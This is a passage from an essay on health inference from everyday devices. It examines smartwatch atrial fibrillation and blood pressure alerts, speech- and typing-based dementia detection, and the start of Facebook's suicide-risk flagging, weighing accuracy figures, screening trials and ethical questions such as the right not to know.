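Smartwatch alerts are the best-measured examples of ambient inference. A doctor can check an irregular heartbeat alert by recording the heart's rhythm with electrodes, and the wearer can check a high blood pressure alert with an inflatable cuff. Researchers have made both comparisons in large groups of people, so the accuracy figures are much more reliable than those for a search engine's guess about cancer.

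The irregular heartbeat is atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating steadily. Blood can pool there and clot, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *Continuous heart rhythm monitoring and treatment if indicated does not prevent stroke* (2021), the disorder makes a stroke five times as likely. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, reduce that risk but can cause bleeding. Atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure often produce no symptoms, so many people have one or the other without knowing.

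### How light on the wrist becomes an alert

The back of the watch shines light into the skin, and a sensor measures how much returns. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood through the wrist, which changes how much light is reflected, so the sensor records a wave for every beat. In *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, Abdelrazik, Eldesouky and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity through electrodes and remains the standard for diagnosis. The optical method is indirect, and movement or a shift of the sensor on the skin distorts the signal.

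The rhythm alert is based on the intervals between heartbeats. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025) describe the version that Apple tested in *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* The watch took a one-minute reading every two hours. If a reading looked irregular, the watch began taking one every 15 minutes, and it alerted the wearer once five out of six were irregular. Continuous atrial fibrillation would therefore have to last at least an hour and a quarter to set off an alert. The watch would miss most shorter episodes, and any that occurred while the wearer was moving.

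Blood pressure is harder, because the watch cannot measure it. In *Hypertension Notification Feature on Apple Watch*, Apple (2025) describes a method with three steps:

1. About every two hours, while the wearer sits still, the watch records 60 seconds of pulse. A neural network reduces the recording to a set of features of the signal. Apple trained this network on pulse recordings alone, without any information about blood pressure.
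2. Simpler statistical models turn those features into a risk score for hypertension, the medical name for persistently high blood pressure. Apple trained these models on people who also measured themselves at home with a cuff.
3. The software discards readings taken during sleep, averages the remaining scores over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold.

If the average exceeds the threshold, the watch notifies the wearer of possible hypertension but doesn't give a blood pressure reading. Then a new 30-day period begins. Apple set the threshold to keep false alarms low, accepting that the watch would miss many people with hypertension.

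### What the Apple Heart Study measured

*Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) is an Apple-funded study of 419,297 Apple Watch owners who said they did not have atrial fibrillation. During monitoring, which typically lasted about four months, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received an alert. The researchers then offered these participants a video consultation and an adhesive ECG patch to wear for up to a week.

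Only 450 people, about a fifth of those alerted, sent back a patch with usable data. The patches showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of these people, or roughly 150. But Perez and colleagues also reported a positive predictive value of 0.84. The two figures seem at first to conflict because both look like the share of alerts that were correct.

The 34% is the share of patch wearers who had atrial fibrillation at some point during the week they wore the patch. They put it on an average of 13 days after the alert. Suppose a man's watch alerts him on the first of the month, during a three-hour episode. He puts on the patch on the fourteenth, and his heart beats normally all week. He is then among the 66% in whom the patch found nothing, even though the alert was correct. Stanford Medicine (2019), whose researchers led the study, notes that such a result is unsurprising because atrial fibrillation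 comes and goes.

The 0.84 comes from people who received further alerts while wearing both the watch and the patch. In 84% of those cases, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at the time of the alert. This is a fair test of the sensor, but it covers only people who had already had one alert, about a third of whom had atrial fibrillation that week. Predictive value rises with the base rate, so a first alert to an ordinary wearer is probably right less than 84% of the time. It is probably right more than 34% of the time, at least if the people who returned their patches resemble those who did not.

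A study by Fitbit, with 455,699 participants, had similar results. Abdelrazik and colleagues report that patches found atrial fibrillation in 32% of the alerted people who returned them, and that 98% of the alerts given while a patch was also recording were correct. The better sensor did not raise the 32% figure, which depends mostly on how often the condition returns within a week.

These figures don't measure how many cases the watch misses. That would require giving patches to a sample of people who had received no alert, which Johnson and colleagues note that none of the large studies did. The nearest evidence comes from the Fitbit study, where even among people who had already been alerted, the device gave a further alert during only 67.6% of the cases of atrial fibrillation that the patches detected.

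The Apple study also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the alerts prevented any strokes. It did show that the alerts often pointed to a real disorder, and that 76% of the alerted people who answered a survey contacted a study doctor or another doctor.

### More diagnoses without clearly fewer strokes

A Danish trial called LOOP tested whether finding more atrial fibrillation prevents strokes. Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021), in *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, recruited 6,004 people between 70 and 90 years old. None had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, but all had at least one other risk factor for stroke, such as diabetes or high blood pressure. A quarter of them, chosen at random, received a small ECG recorder under the skin that monitored their hearts continuously. If it detected an episode of six minutes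 or more, doctors offered anticoagulants. The others had their usual care. After about five years, the results were as follows:

| | Implanted recorder (1,501 people) | Usual care (4,503 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 32% | 12% |
| Took anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke, or a clot in another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| Died | 11.2% | 11.3% |

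The recorder nearly tripled the number of diagnoses, and most of the people diagnosed began treatment. But the differences in strokes and bleeding were small enough to be due to chance, according to the American Heart Association's *LOOP Study Data Summary Slide* (2021). A trial of this size could have missed a modest reduction in strokes. It does show that a large rise in correct diagnoses, followed by the recommended drug, can leave patients without a clear benefit.

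The most likely reason is that the recorder found a milder form of the disorder. Doctors had learned the dangers of atrial fibrillation from patients diagnosed through symptoms or routine examinations. Continuous monitoring also picks up brief episodes that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the monitored group, only 6% had an episode longer than 24 hours, according to *Age and Sex Specific Prevalence of Clinical and Screen-Detected Atrial Fibrillation*, and short episodes seem to carry less risk. A later analysis of the same trial, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, found that clots from the heart had caused relatively few of the strokes. Some of the extra diagnoses were therefore probably overdiagnosis, and Svendsen and colleagues concluded that "not all atrial fibrillation is worth screening for".

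A Swedish trial called STROKESTOP had a more encouraging result. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) describes how the trial randomly assigned 28,768 people aged 75 or 76 to be invited for screening or not. Those who accepted used a handheld ECG device twice a day for two weeks. The screening found new atrial fibrillation in only 3% of them, but after several years the invited group had slightly fewer strokes, clots, serious bleeds and deaths combined. Even a small difference is noteworthy because about half of those invited never took part. Brief spot checks are more likely to catch people who spend a lot of time in atrial fibrillation, who also have the most to gain from treatment.

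A watch takes occasional readings and can detect only episodes that last more than an hour, so what it can detect is closer to the Swedish device than to the Danish implant. The LOOP result therefore may not fully apply to watches. But watch wearers are very different from the participants in either trial. The average age in the Apple study was 41. Even those found to have atrial fibrillation were 59 on average, and Johnson and colleagues think many of them had such a low risk of stroke that anticoagulants would not have helped.

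Official advice is correspondingly cautious. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend screening people without symptoms for atrial fibrillation. European advice at that time, according to *Is machine learning the future for atrial fibrillation screening?*, supported only opportunistic checks, in which a doctor takes the pulse of a patient who has come in about something else. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines now recommend checking the rhythm of everyone aged 65 or over during ordinary medical visits, and considering a longer ECG screen from 75, or from 65 in people with other risk factors. Neither body recommends screening healthy 41-year-olds.

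### The accuracy of blood pressure alerts

Apple tested the blood pressure feature on adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with a cuff twice a day. Of the 2,229 people who enrolled, 1,863 supplied enough data to analyse. Of these, 585 had hypertension by the American definition, which for home readings is an average of at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower. The watch alerted 241 of the 585, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, so its specificity was 92.3%.

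The watch detected 54% of people with stage 2 hypertension, the more severe category, and 30% of those with stage 1. Of the 99 people it wrongly alerted, 53 had blood pressure that was above normal but below the cut-off for hypertension. Apple argues that such people may benefit from talking to a doctor and changing their habits. That may well be true, but Wilson and Jungner wanted trials of treatment for this borderline group before anyone sent out warnings.

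In 2026 Jordana Cohen of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues estimated, in a letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, what these rates would mean for Americans who do not know of any problem with their blood pressure. Lin (2026), in *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, summarises the calculation. The team took the share of each age group with undiagnosed hypertension from a national health survey and applied Apple's sensitivity and specificity to it. For every thousand people, the counts come out like this:

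| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Have it and get an alert | 58 | 185 |
| Do not have it but get an alert | 66 | 42 |
| Chance of hypertension after an alert | 47% | 81% |
| Have it but get no alert | 82 | 265 |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 9% | 34% |

(Cohen and colleagues give 10% for the last figure in the younger group, presumably because they worked from unrounded numbers.)

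An alert is informative at any age. A person under 30 has a 14% chance of hypertension before an alert and about a 50% chance after one. For a person of 60 or over, the chance rises from 45% to 81%. Across all eligible adults, MedTech Dive reports, about 69% of those alerted would have hypertension. These alerts are far more likely to be right than a search engine's warning of pancreatic cancer could be, mainly because high blood pressure is so common.

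The estimates assume that the watch works equally well for everyone, but in Apple's own results it caught a smaller share of cases in people under 60 and also gave them fewer false alarms. The true figures for each age group could be somewhat higher or lower. The validation also covered a single 30-day period, whereas a user who leaves the feature on goes through about twelve a year. If errors in each period were independent, a 7.7% false alarm rate would mean that about 62% of healthy users got at least one false alarm within a year. The real figure must be lower because the same people tend to get repeated false alarms, but Apple's paper does not report it.

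Google has since compared its own watch with the clinic measurement that doctors usually rely on. In a study published in *Nature* in November 2026, 196 people wore the watch, had their blood pressure taken in a clinic, and then wore a cuff for 24 hours, which is the most reliable method. 赵's *智能手表也能检测高血压了* (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that the watch found 65.8% of the cases of hypertension and the clinic measurement found 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both had a specificity of 90%. A single clinic visit is thus less reliable than most people suppose, which is a point in the watch's favour. IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026) reports that 80.6% of the participants flagged by the watch had hypertension. However, the published rates together imply that nearly four in ten participants had the condition, so this figure would probably be lower among young wearers, who are less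 likely to have it.

### What it means to get no alert

For someone aged 60 or over, a month without an alert lowers the chance of hypertension only from 45% to 34%. Of every thousand such people, 773 would get no alert, and 265 of those would have hypertension. Getting no alert is least reassuring in the groups that most need checking. Among Black Americans, it lowers the chance from 36% to 26%, according to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability*.

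Yom-Tov and Cherlow worried that people whose search engine monitored their health would put off seeing a doctor if they received no warning. Cohen and colleagues estimated how many watch users could make that mistake about their blood pressure, but did not follow users to see how many skipped their ordinary checks. American guidelines advise a blood pressure check every year from the age of 40, and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. A trial could compare how often people keep to that schedule with the feature on and off.

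Apple warns users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert. The warning is right, but it doesn't include how many cases the watch misses. In Apple's own study it missed almost three in five, while a user could take "not everyone" to mean one in twenty. A user of 65 could make a better decision if the set-up screen gave the study's figure and advised having a cuff measurement anyway.

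### Worry, further tests and crowded clinics

Perez and colleagues received no reports of serious harm from the app. Milder effects such as anxiety are harder to measure, and the evidence on anxiety is thin. In a Michigan study, *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, researchers questioned 76 people who had contacted them after an alert about an irregular heartbeat. About a third reported mild anxiety and 8% moderate anxiety, while the average score was too low to count as an anxiety disorder. Only 5 of the 86 people in the full group turned out to have atrial fibrillation. Most of the alerts came from a home blood pressure cuff, and just four people remembered getting one from their watch. People who contact a research team about an alert may also be more worried than those who ignore it. The study gives a rough idea of how people react to such alerts, but it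 is weak evidence of how often watches upset them.

*Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) draws on interviews with 43 Danish general practitioners. One described patients who came in because their watch had given an alarm for atrial fibrillation. The doctor could not use the watch's result, so did an ECG in the clinic, found nothing, and sent them to a cardiologist for several days of monitoring. Another said that such data occasionally leads to the discovery of an unknown medical problem, but usually creates a new worry with no medical consequences and can distract from something more important. These doctors do not see the people who ignore their alerts or those who are glad of them, so their accounts cannot establish how common each outcome is. They do show that publicly funded clinics handle the follow-up work created by companies'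 alerts.

Johnson and colleagues estimated how much ECG monitoring smartwatch alerts could lead to. They assumed 560 million watch users worldwide, an alert rate of 0.8%, and a week of monitoring for everyone alerted, which comes to 31 million days of recordings. They expected this to confirm 3.5 million cases of atrial fibrillation, which looks too high. If ECG patches find it in a third of alerted people, as they did in the Apple and Fitbit studies, the number would be about 1.5 million.

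Clinics have limited numbers of monitors and staff to read the results. Johnson and colleagues point out that patients who have just had a stroke often get less monitoring than doctors recommend, because of cost and limited access. Monitoring finds atrial fibrillation in 15% to 24% of stroke patients, a lower share than among people alerted by a watch. The argument for putting stroke patients first is that they are at high risk of another stroke, so a diagnosis is much more likely to help them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a watch with its own ECG sensor could ask the wearer to make a recording after an alert, and that software could send it to a doctor only if it showed an abnormal rhythm. That would shift part of the follow-up back to the company's device, with little effort for the user.

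### Screening that no health service ordered

Apple's validation paper describes the blood pressure feature as "unlike a screening or diagnostic test" because it works passively and opportunistically. But one of the Danish doctors called heart rhythm alerts "unauthorized screening". Patients were arriving with a diagnosis although the doctor had not ordered any tests.

The doctor's word, "screening", is more accurate, because Apple presents the feature as a way to reach people with undiagnosed hypertension, even when they are not checking their blood pressure or seeing a doctor. Collecting the data in the background does not change that purpose. The distinction matters because a screening programme must be shown to do more good than harm, whereas the two main goals of Apple's study were to measure sensitivity and specificity.

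"Unauthorized" needs some qualification, since the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the blood pressure feature in September 2025. Green and colleagues write that wearables escape the rules for medical devices, which is too sweeping for this feature. Their main complaint still applies to it. They argue that the big technology companies have studied only the accuracy of their tests and not their clinical utility, meaning whether finding the condition leads to better health.

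They call the result a "temporal disruption of evidence". Normally, researchers show that a screening test helps people before a health service introduces it. With watches, the company introduces the test, millions of people use it, and independent researchers later try to find out whether it was a good idea. In the meantime, Green and colleagues argue, customers become research subjects, while patients and public health services pay for the follow-up. They want companies to provide evidence of health benefits before release.

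In October 2026, eight years after the Apple Heart Study finished recruiting, El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues published *From wrist to heart*, a review of research on wearable and portable ECG devices that use AI. They found many studies of accuracy but still little evidence that better detection improves patients' health or makes health services more efficient. They also noted that it may be unclear which clinician is responsible for data a patient has recorded at home.

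There is a good reply to Green and colleagues, at least on blood pressure. Users must switch the alerts on, and the set-up process explains what the feature looks for. That is much better consent than a search engine obtains when it analyses old queries. Apple, citing the World Health Organization, says more than 1.3 billion adults have hypertension and about half of them do not know it. People can do the second test at home with a cuff, and the alert encourages them to do so for seven days before seeing a doctor. Effective treatments are well established. Hypertension is therefore an excellent candidate for screening on several of Wilson and Jungner's criteria. Requiring a long trial before release would also leave some people untreated while it ran. Adam Bress of the University of Utah, the senior author of the *JAMA* letter, said it would be "a good thing" if the alerts brought people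 in for proper measurement and treatment.

The same reply is weaker for heart rhythm alerts. Consent is just as good, but checking an alert can take a week of ECG monitoring, and the usual treatment can cause serious bleeding in people who may not have needed it. The rhythm sensor is probably more accurate, but the blood pressure alert is easier to justify because a false alarm is easy to correct and an accurate alert leads to a treatment that works.

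Even for blood pressure, an alert helps only if treatment follows. Lin cites survey data showing that nearly 80% of American adults with hypertension had readings above the target, and that fewer than 40% of those were taking medication for it. A watch could help the many who did not know they had hypertension, if they have a doctor to go to. Others already knew, but their doctors had not started or increased treatment. A company could measure how much its alerts help by releasing a feature to randomly chosen users first and to the rest a year or two later, then comparing how many in each group had their blood pressure under control.

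## Signs of dementia in speech and typing

A warning of dementia is much harder to check or act on than a blood pressure alert, which a person can confirm with a cuff and treat with a drug that works. Dementia is a progressive decline in memory, reasoning and communication that interferes with everyday life, and Alzheimer's disease causes 60% to 70% of cases. A milder decline, called mild cognitive impairment, often comes first and leaves people largely independent.

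In *Ethical issues when using digital biomarkers and artificial intelligence*, Ford, Milne and Curlewis (2023) cite a review that found 62% of dementia cases were undetected, and a British study in which people waited an average of three and a half years between meeting the criteria for dementia and getting a diagnosis. Software that analysed speech or typing might shorten that wait. But Ford and colleagues conclude that digital detection of early dementia does not meet the standard for a screening programme set by Wilson and Jungner's ten criteria. The requirements for an accepted treatment and an agreed policy on whom to treat as a patient are particularly hard to meet.

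### From a recording to a classification

Much of the research on speech uses one drawing, the Cookie Theft picture, which shows a child stealing biscuits in a kitchen. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, built a conventional system to compare with their own. It works in four steps:

1. A microphone records someone describing the picture, usually for a minute or so.
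2. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
3. One neural network converts the sound into a set of numbers, known as acoustic features, which can reflect pauses and intonation. A second network does the same for the words in the transcript.
4. A classifier combines the two sets and estimates how likely it is that the speaker is impaired. It has learned to do this from speakers whose condition the researchers already knew.

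The method can work because people with early Alzheimer's disease hesitate and repeat themselves more, struggle to find words, and use vague expressions or misplaced pronouns.

Large language models can replace some of these steps. In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer "AD", for Alzheimer's disease, or "Healthy" from the transcript alone. Cui and colleagues' main system instead processes the sound directly, which preserves pauses and tone of voice, and writes an explanation of each result. Clinicians rated these explanations highly, but they were judging whether an explanation fitted the recording and the system's conclusion, not whether the conclusion was correct. A mistaken result could therefore come with a convincing explanation.

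### Good scores on one set of recordings

Taherinezhad and colleagues used recordings of 237 people, about half of them impaired. They tested their models on 71 speakers kept out of training. One of the better models found 28 of the 35 impaired speakers and wrongly flagged 6 of the 36 healthy ones. The impaired speakers averaged about 19 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, where a score below 24 usually indicates impairment, so many were well past the earliest stage.

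The audio model in the 2026 study was right 89% of the time on 330 English speakers, most of them from the same archive that the 2025 study used, and 86% of the time on an existing set of 175 Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues also recruited 166 people in Beijing, where accuracy fell to between 51% and 64%, depending on the speaking task. The Beijing test was harder because the model had to separate normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia-level impairment, so a random guess would be right only a third of the time. The English test had two categories and no mild cases. But early detection is meant to find mild cases. The model did best in Beijing when people talked freely about their families, hobbies and health, which is also the closest task to what people might say to a voice assistant.

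General-purpose models that haven't been trained for the task do worse. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, asked eight audio models whether speakers were impaired. The models' accuracy, averaged over the impaired and healthy groups, ranged from 49%, which is no better than guessing, to 75%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the numbers that some of these models compute internally while processing a recording. Its AUC was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. An operator may therefore be able to build a good detector from an assistant that answers the question badly.

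### Keystrokes without the words

Typing can reveal impairment even if the software never examines what a person writes. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing* (2025) measured how long people held each key, how quickly they moved to the next key or to the delete key, and how far each tap landed from the key's centre. The study's phone software withholds the content of messages to protect privacy, but this does not prevent this kind of inference.

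*Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Park, 2024) reports a study in South Korea in which 64 healthy older people and 47 with mild cognitive impairment used a keyboard app for a month. The impaired group took an average of 1.35 seconds between releasing one key and pressing the next, compared with 0.62 seconds for the healthy group. A cut-off of 0.88 seconds correctly classified 97.9% of the impaired group and 96.9% of the healthy group.

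These figures are probably too high. Park chose the cut-off that best separated impaired from unimpaired people among the 111 participants, then reported accuracy on those same participants. The study also gives the number of impaired people as 47 in most places but 35 in the count of typing sessions. Nobody has yet confirmed the result in a comparable new group. *Passive Smartphone Sensing Reveals Gait and Typing Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment* (Shen, Benge and colleagues, 2026) found that impaired people varied more in how long they held keys down, but only four of its 21 participants were impaired.

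### The same detector among people of working age

The 2025 speech model flagged 28 of 35 impaired speakers (a sensitivity of 80%) and correctly cleared 30 of 36 unimpaired speakers (a specificity of 83%). About half the speakers in the test were impaired, and 28 of the model's 34 flags (82%) were correct.

Now suppose that a company runs the model on a million users of working age, of whom 1 in 1,000 has dementia. (The base rate is an assumption, but it has to be low, since Ford and colleagues put the figure at only about 7% for people over 65, and the risk rises steeply with age.) The calculation is:

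- True flags: 1,000 × 28/35 = 800
- False flags: 999,000 × 6/36 = 166,500
- Positive predictive value: 800 ÷ 167,300 = 0.5%

| People examined | Share with the condition | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 test speakers | 49% | 28 | 6 | 82% |
| A million people over 65 | 7.1% | 56,800 | 154,800 | 27% |
| A million people of working age | 0.1% | 800 | 166,500 | 0.5% |

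About one flagged worker in 200 would have dementia. The test included only 36 healthy speakers, so the true rate of false flags could easily be half as high, but even then only about one flagged worker in 100 would have dementia. With a detector that had the sensitivity and specificity of Park's keyboard, the share in this population would still be just 3%. Ford and colleagues calculate that 42% of flagged British people over 65 would have dementia, assuming 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which they consider representative of some of the best digital methods.

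Keyboard software might detect signs of dementia more accurately if it compared each person's typing with their own past typing, because it wouldn't flag someone who has always typed slowly. This is plausible, but testing it would require a study that follows many people for years, including some who develop dementia.

### Treatments that help a little

In January 2023, Ford and colleagues wrote that no treatment changed the course of dementia, but this soon stopped being true. Two antibody drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. In lecanemab's main trial, people with early disease taking it declined by 0.45 points less over 18 months than those on placebo, on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of people on the drug and 2% of those on placebo. Donanemab's main trial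 showed a somewhat larger benefit and more frequent swelling. Most people with swelling have no symptoms, but some patients have died.

Several European health systems have decided against paying for these Alzheimer's drugs. *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (Marshall, 2026) reports that NICE, which assesses medicines for Britain's National Health Service, had rejected both drugs and was in talks with their makers. *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that Spain confirmed its refusal to fund them in October 2026. In November the Danish Medicines Council declined to recommend an Alzheimer's medicine, and the headline of *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke medicin mod Alzheimers* (Lassen, 2026) cites the risk of serious side effects. Treatments now exist, but these decisions make it hard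 to call them "accepted", as Wilson and Jungner's criterion requires.

Better drugs may be coming. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports interim results for diranersen, a twice-yearly injection that targets another protein, tau. After 96 weeks, people on the most promising dose had declined 1.09 points (38%) less on the same 18-point scale than people who had started on placebo. This was a mid-stage trial in people who already had early disease, and larger trials have to confirm the result.

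These drugs are meant for the early stages, so someone who waits years for a diagnosis may miss the chance to take them. This is a good reason to find people with mild symptoms sooner. But a trial called TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is still testing whether treating people before they have symptoms delays the disease, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

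The same article describes a blood test for pTau217, a form of tau, that can identify amyloid in people who already have cognitive impairment. Following up a flag with this test could be much easier than with a brain scan or spinal tap. But a positive result would be hard to interpret in a healthy fifty-year-old. Some people die with amyloid plaques and no dementia, so the test could detect amyloid correctly and still lead to overdiagnosis.

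In 2020 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults without symptoms for cognitive impairment, and the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend screening for dementia. Ford and colleagues found only one substantial trial of dementia screening in primary care, in Indiana. After a year, screening had made no difference to how much health care people used, how many planned their future care, or how often doctors recognised the disease.

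### Who counts as a patient

Doctors also disagree about how to treat people with mild cognitive impairment. Ford and colleagues report that only around 10% of them are diagnosed with dementia in each following year, and that up to 18% return to normal. Nobody can reliably predict how a particular person's condition will develop.

Two of the studies above used versions of the same 30-point test, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, but their cut-offs for impairment differ. A score of 24 counts as mild impairment in the Beijing study, but it is above the cut-off Park gives for the Korean version. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as schooling, but an operator with users in both countries would still have to decide whether the same performance counts as impairment.

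### Distress, stigma and practical losses

Half of British adults say dementia is the condition they most fear getting. In the Indiana trial, 38% of eligible people refused to take part, and those who gave reasons mentioned emotional distress and losing their independence. Of the people who took part and screened positive, two-thirds refused further tests. Those who refused were more likely to live alone and to see dementia as stigmatised. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people with dementia who live with a partner are twice as likely to be diagnosed. People who have nobody at home to notice a change may therefore also be the least willing to follow up a warning.

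People also worry about losing their health insurance, driving licence or job after a diagnosis. Ford and colleagues report these fears but don't measure how often they come true. The fears are plausible, though, and an early flag could cause such losses long before the disease would have. Insurers have begun to include early detection tools in their health programmes. If an insurer or employer obtained a company's list of flagged users, people flagged wrongly could suffer as much as those flagged correctly, since the list would not distinguish between them.

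Driving is harder to judge, because other people's safety is involved. About a third of drivers with dementia continue to drive in its early stages, which justifies a proper driving assessment for people with a diagnosis. But slowed typing is hardly grounds for reporting someone, because such a flag would often be wrong.

Ford and colleagues would rule out detection across a whole population until treatment works better when started early, doctors can predict who will progress, the test is accurate and cheap, and clinics can support the people it identifies. They also want each person to choose detection freely, with full information and guaranteed confidentiality.

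### The right not to know

The right not to know is a person's claim not to be told about their own health. A European convention on medicine and human rights recognised it in 1997. Much of the philosophical debate concerns genetic tests, especially for diseases that doctors can predict but not cure.

The bioethicist Roberto Andorno bases the right not to know on autonomy: people may decide how much to learn about their future, provided they have stated their wishes and their ignorance does not put others at serious risk. The legal scholar Graeme Laurie bases it on privacy and argues that unwanted knowledge can intrude even on people who have never expressed a wish either way. Laurie's version is better suited to inferences from ordinary speech or typing, because the user has had no reason to think about the question.

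John Harris and Kirsty Keywood reject the argument from autonomy. They argue that people need relevant facts to run their own lives, so choosing ignorance undermines the autonomy that is supposed to justify it. Rosamond Rhodes argues that anyone who values autonomy even has a duty to learn what bears on their decisions, particularly decisions that affect other people. Both objections are strongest when the information is reliable and would change what a person does. A flag that is right once in 200 times gives a worker little to base a decision on, so even someone who agrees with Rhodes could leave it unread.

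An operator who tries to respect the right not to know by asking users first may still reveal the result. Suppose the keyboard asks a woman, "Would you like to know if your typing shows signs of dementia?" If it asks only flagged users, she can infer most of the answer from being asked, before she has a chance to decline.

The company can avoid this by asking everyone at set-up, before it analyses anything. It should explain that most warnings would be wrong, because knowing this affects people's answers. Ford and colleagues cite surveys in which between 50% and 90% of people were interested in a "predictive" or "reliable" test for future dementia, and note that uncertainty reduces interest. The company should also ask again from time to time, since a new drug could change someone's mind.

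Another option is to offer a test openly. *Digital detection of MCI* (Butler, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apple study that enrolled more than 23,000 American adults to investigate cognitive testing on their own devices. Volunteers in such a study know that someone is assessing their thinking, and they can stop taking part.

### The case for telling people

A person who learns early that they have dementia can make a will, arrange their finances and say what care they want while they still can. They can also join a trial, and researchers need such volunteers because they expect many drugs to work best early in the disease. But these benefits depend on a diagnosis, and a flag is only a reason to seek one. The Indiana trial also found no increase in planning for future care, which suggests that screening alone does not lead people to make these arrangements.

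A better reason to speak is that the cause may be treatable. Depression, an underactive thyroid, a lack of vitamin B12 and the side effects of medicines can make someone slow or confused, and a doctor can check for them. General information shown to all users could describe these causes without mentioning dementia.

Fraud is another danger, since failing memory and judgement make people easier to deceive. A bank could delay unusually large payments to new recipients and ask for a second confirmation. If it did this for all customers, it would protect people with dementia without having to identify them.

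There is less evidence than one might expect that such news devastates people. An American trial called REVEAL, published in 2009, studied 162 adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers randomly chose who would learn whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk. A year later, those who had learned their result were no more anxious or depressed on average than those who had not. Ford and colleagues cite studies that found some effect on lifestyle and planning among people who learned that they had amyloid in their brains.

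These results are weak evidence of how an alert on a phone would affect people. The REVEAL participants had volunteered to learn their risk, the researchers had excluded people with severe anxiety or depression, and trained staff explained the results. Ford and colleagues found little evidence on what happens when people receive such results without support.

### When the person may be unable to consent

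Someone who is correctly flagged may have trouble understanding the flag or deciding what to do. English law presumes that every adult has the capacity to make decisions and judges it separately for each one, so someone who can no longer manage investments may still be able to decide whether to see a doctor. Most people with mild cognitive impairment can make such choices. A company that treated a flag as evidence of incapacity would be wrong about nearly all the working-age people it flagged.

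Researchers can directly test people's capacity to consent. *Detecting Sleep/Wake Rhythm Disruption Related to Cognition in Older Adults* required volunteers to pass a short assessment of this capacity before joining. This protects volunteers, but it also means that such studies provide no data on people who fail the assessment.

A software company usually gets consent once, when someone sets up a device. A man who agrees to monitoring at 60 may have forgotten about it at 75, and he can't withdraw consent he doesn't remember giving. Regular reminders would help at first. He could also decide, while his capacity is not in doubt, whether he wants to be told about signs of dementia and whether anyone else should be.

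Suppose he asked in advance never to be told he has dementia, and he now sends money to strangers every week. Nothing in that request suggests he wanted to be left open to fraud. His bank can hold the payments and ask him to confirm them without mentioning dementia. If he no longer understands what he is confirming, someone has to assess his capacity in person, because the bank cannot do that from his typing.

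## Suicide alerts from Facebook and school monitoring software

Facebook and the companies that monitor school laptops can tell a parent, a school or the police if their software suggests that someone may be thinking of suicide. This goes further than a bank holding a suspicious payment, which it can do without telling anyone why. The person flagged usually has no say. In 2018 Facebook users could avoid this only by not posting or by deleting their accounts, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). Pupils may be unable to avoid monitoring if they have to use a monitored laptop for schoolwork.

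### From a Facebook post to a police call

For years Facebook relied on users to report posts that worried them. After several people broadcast their suicides on its live video service in early 2017, the company began using software to find such posts itself. Facebook (2018) published a technical account of the software, and Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, explained what happened after a flag:

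1. One set of models scores the words of a post, and another scores the comments below it. A comment like "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgent danger than "Call anytime".
2. A further model combines these scores with other details, such as the hour and the day of the week.
3. If the result is high enough, the post goes to a specially trained employee. Posts that users report go through the same review.
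4. If the reviewer thinks the person is at risk, Facebook shows them helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger looks imminent, the company may call the local authorities.

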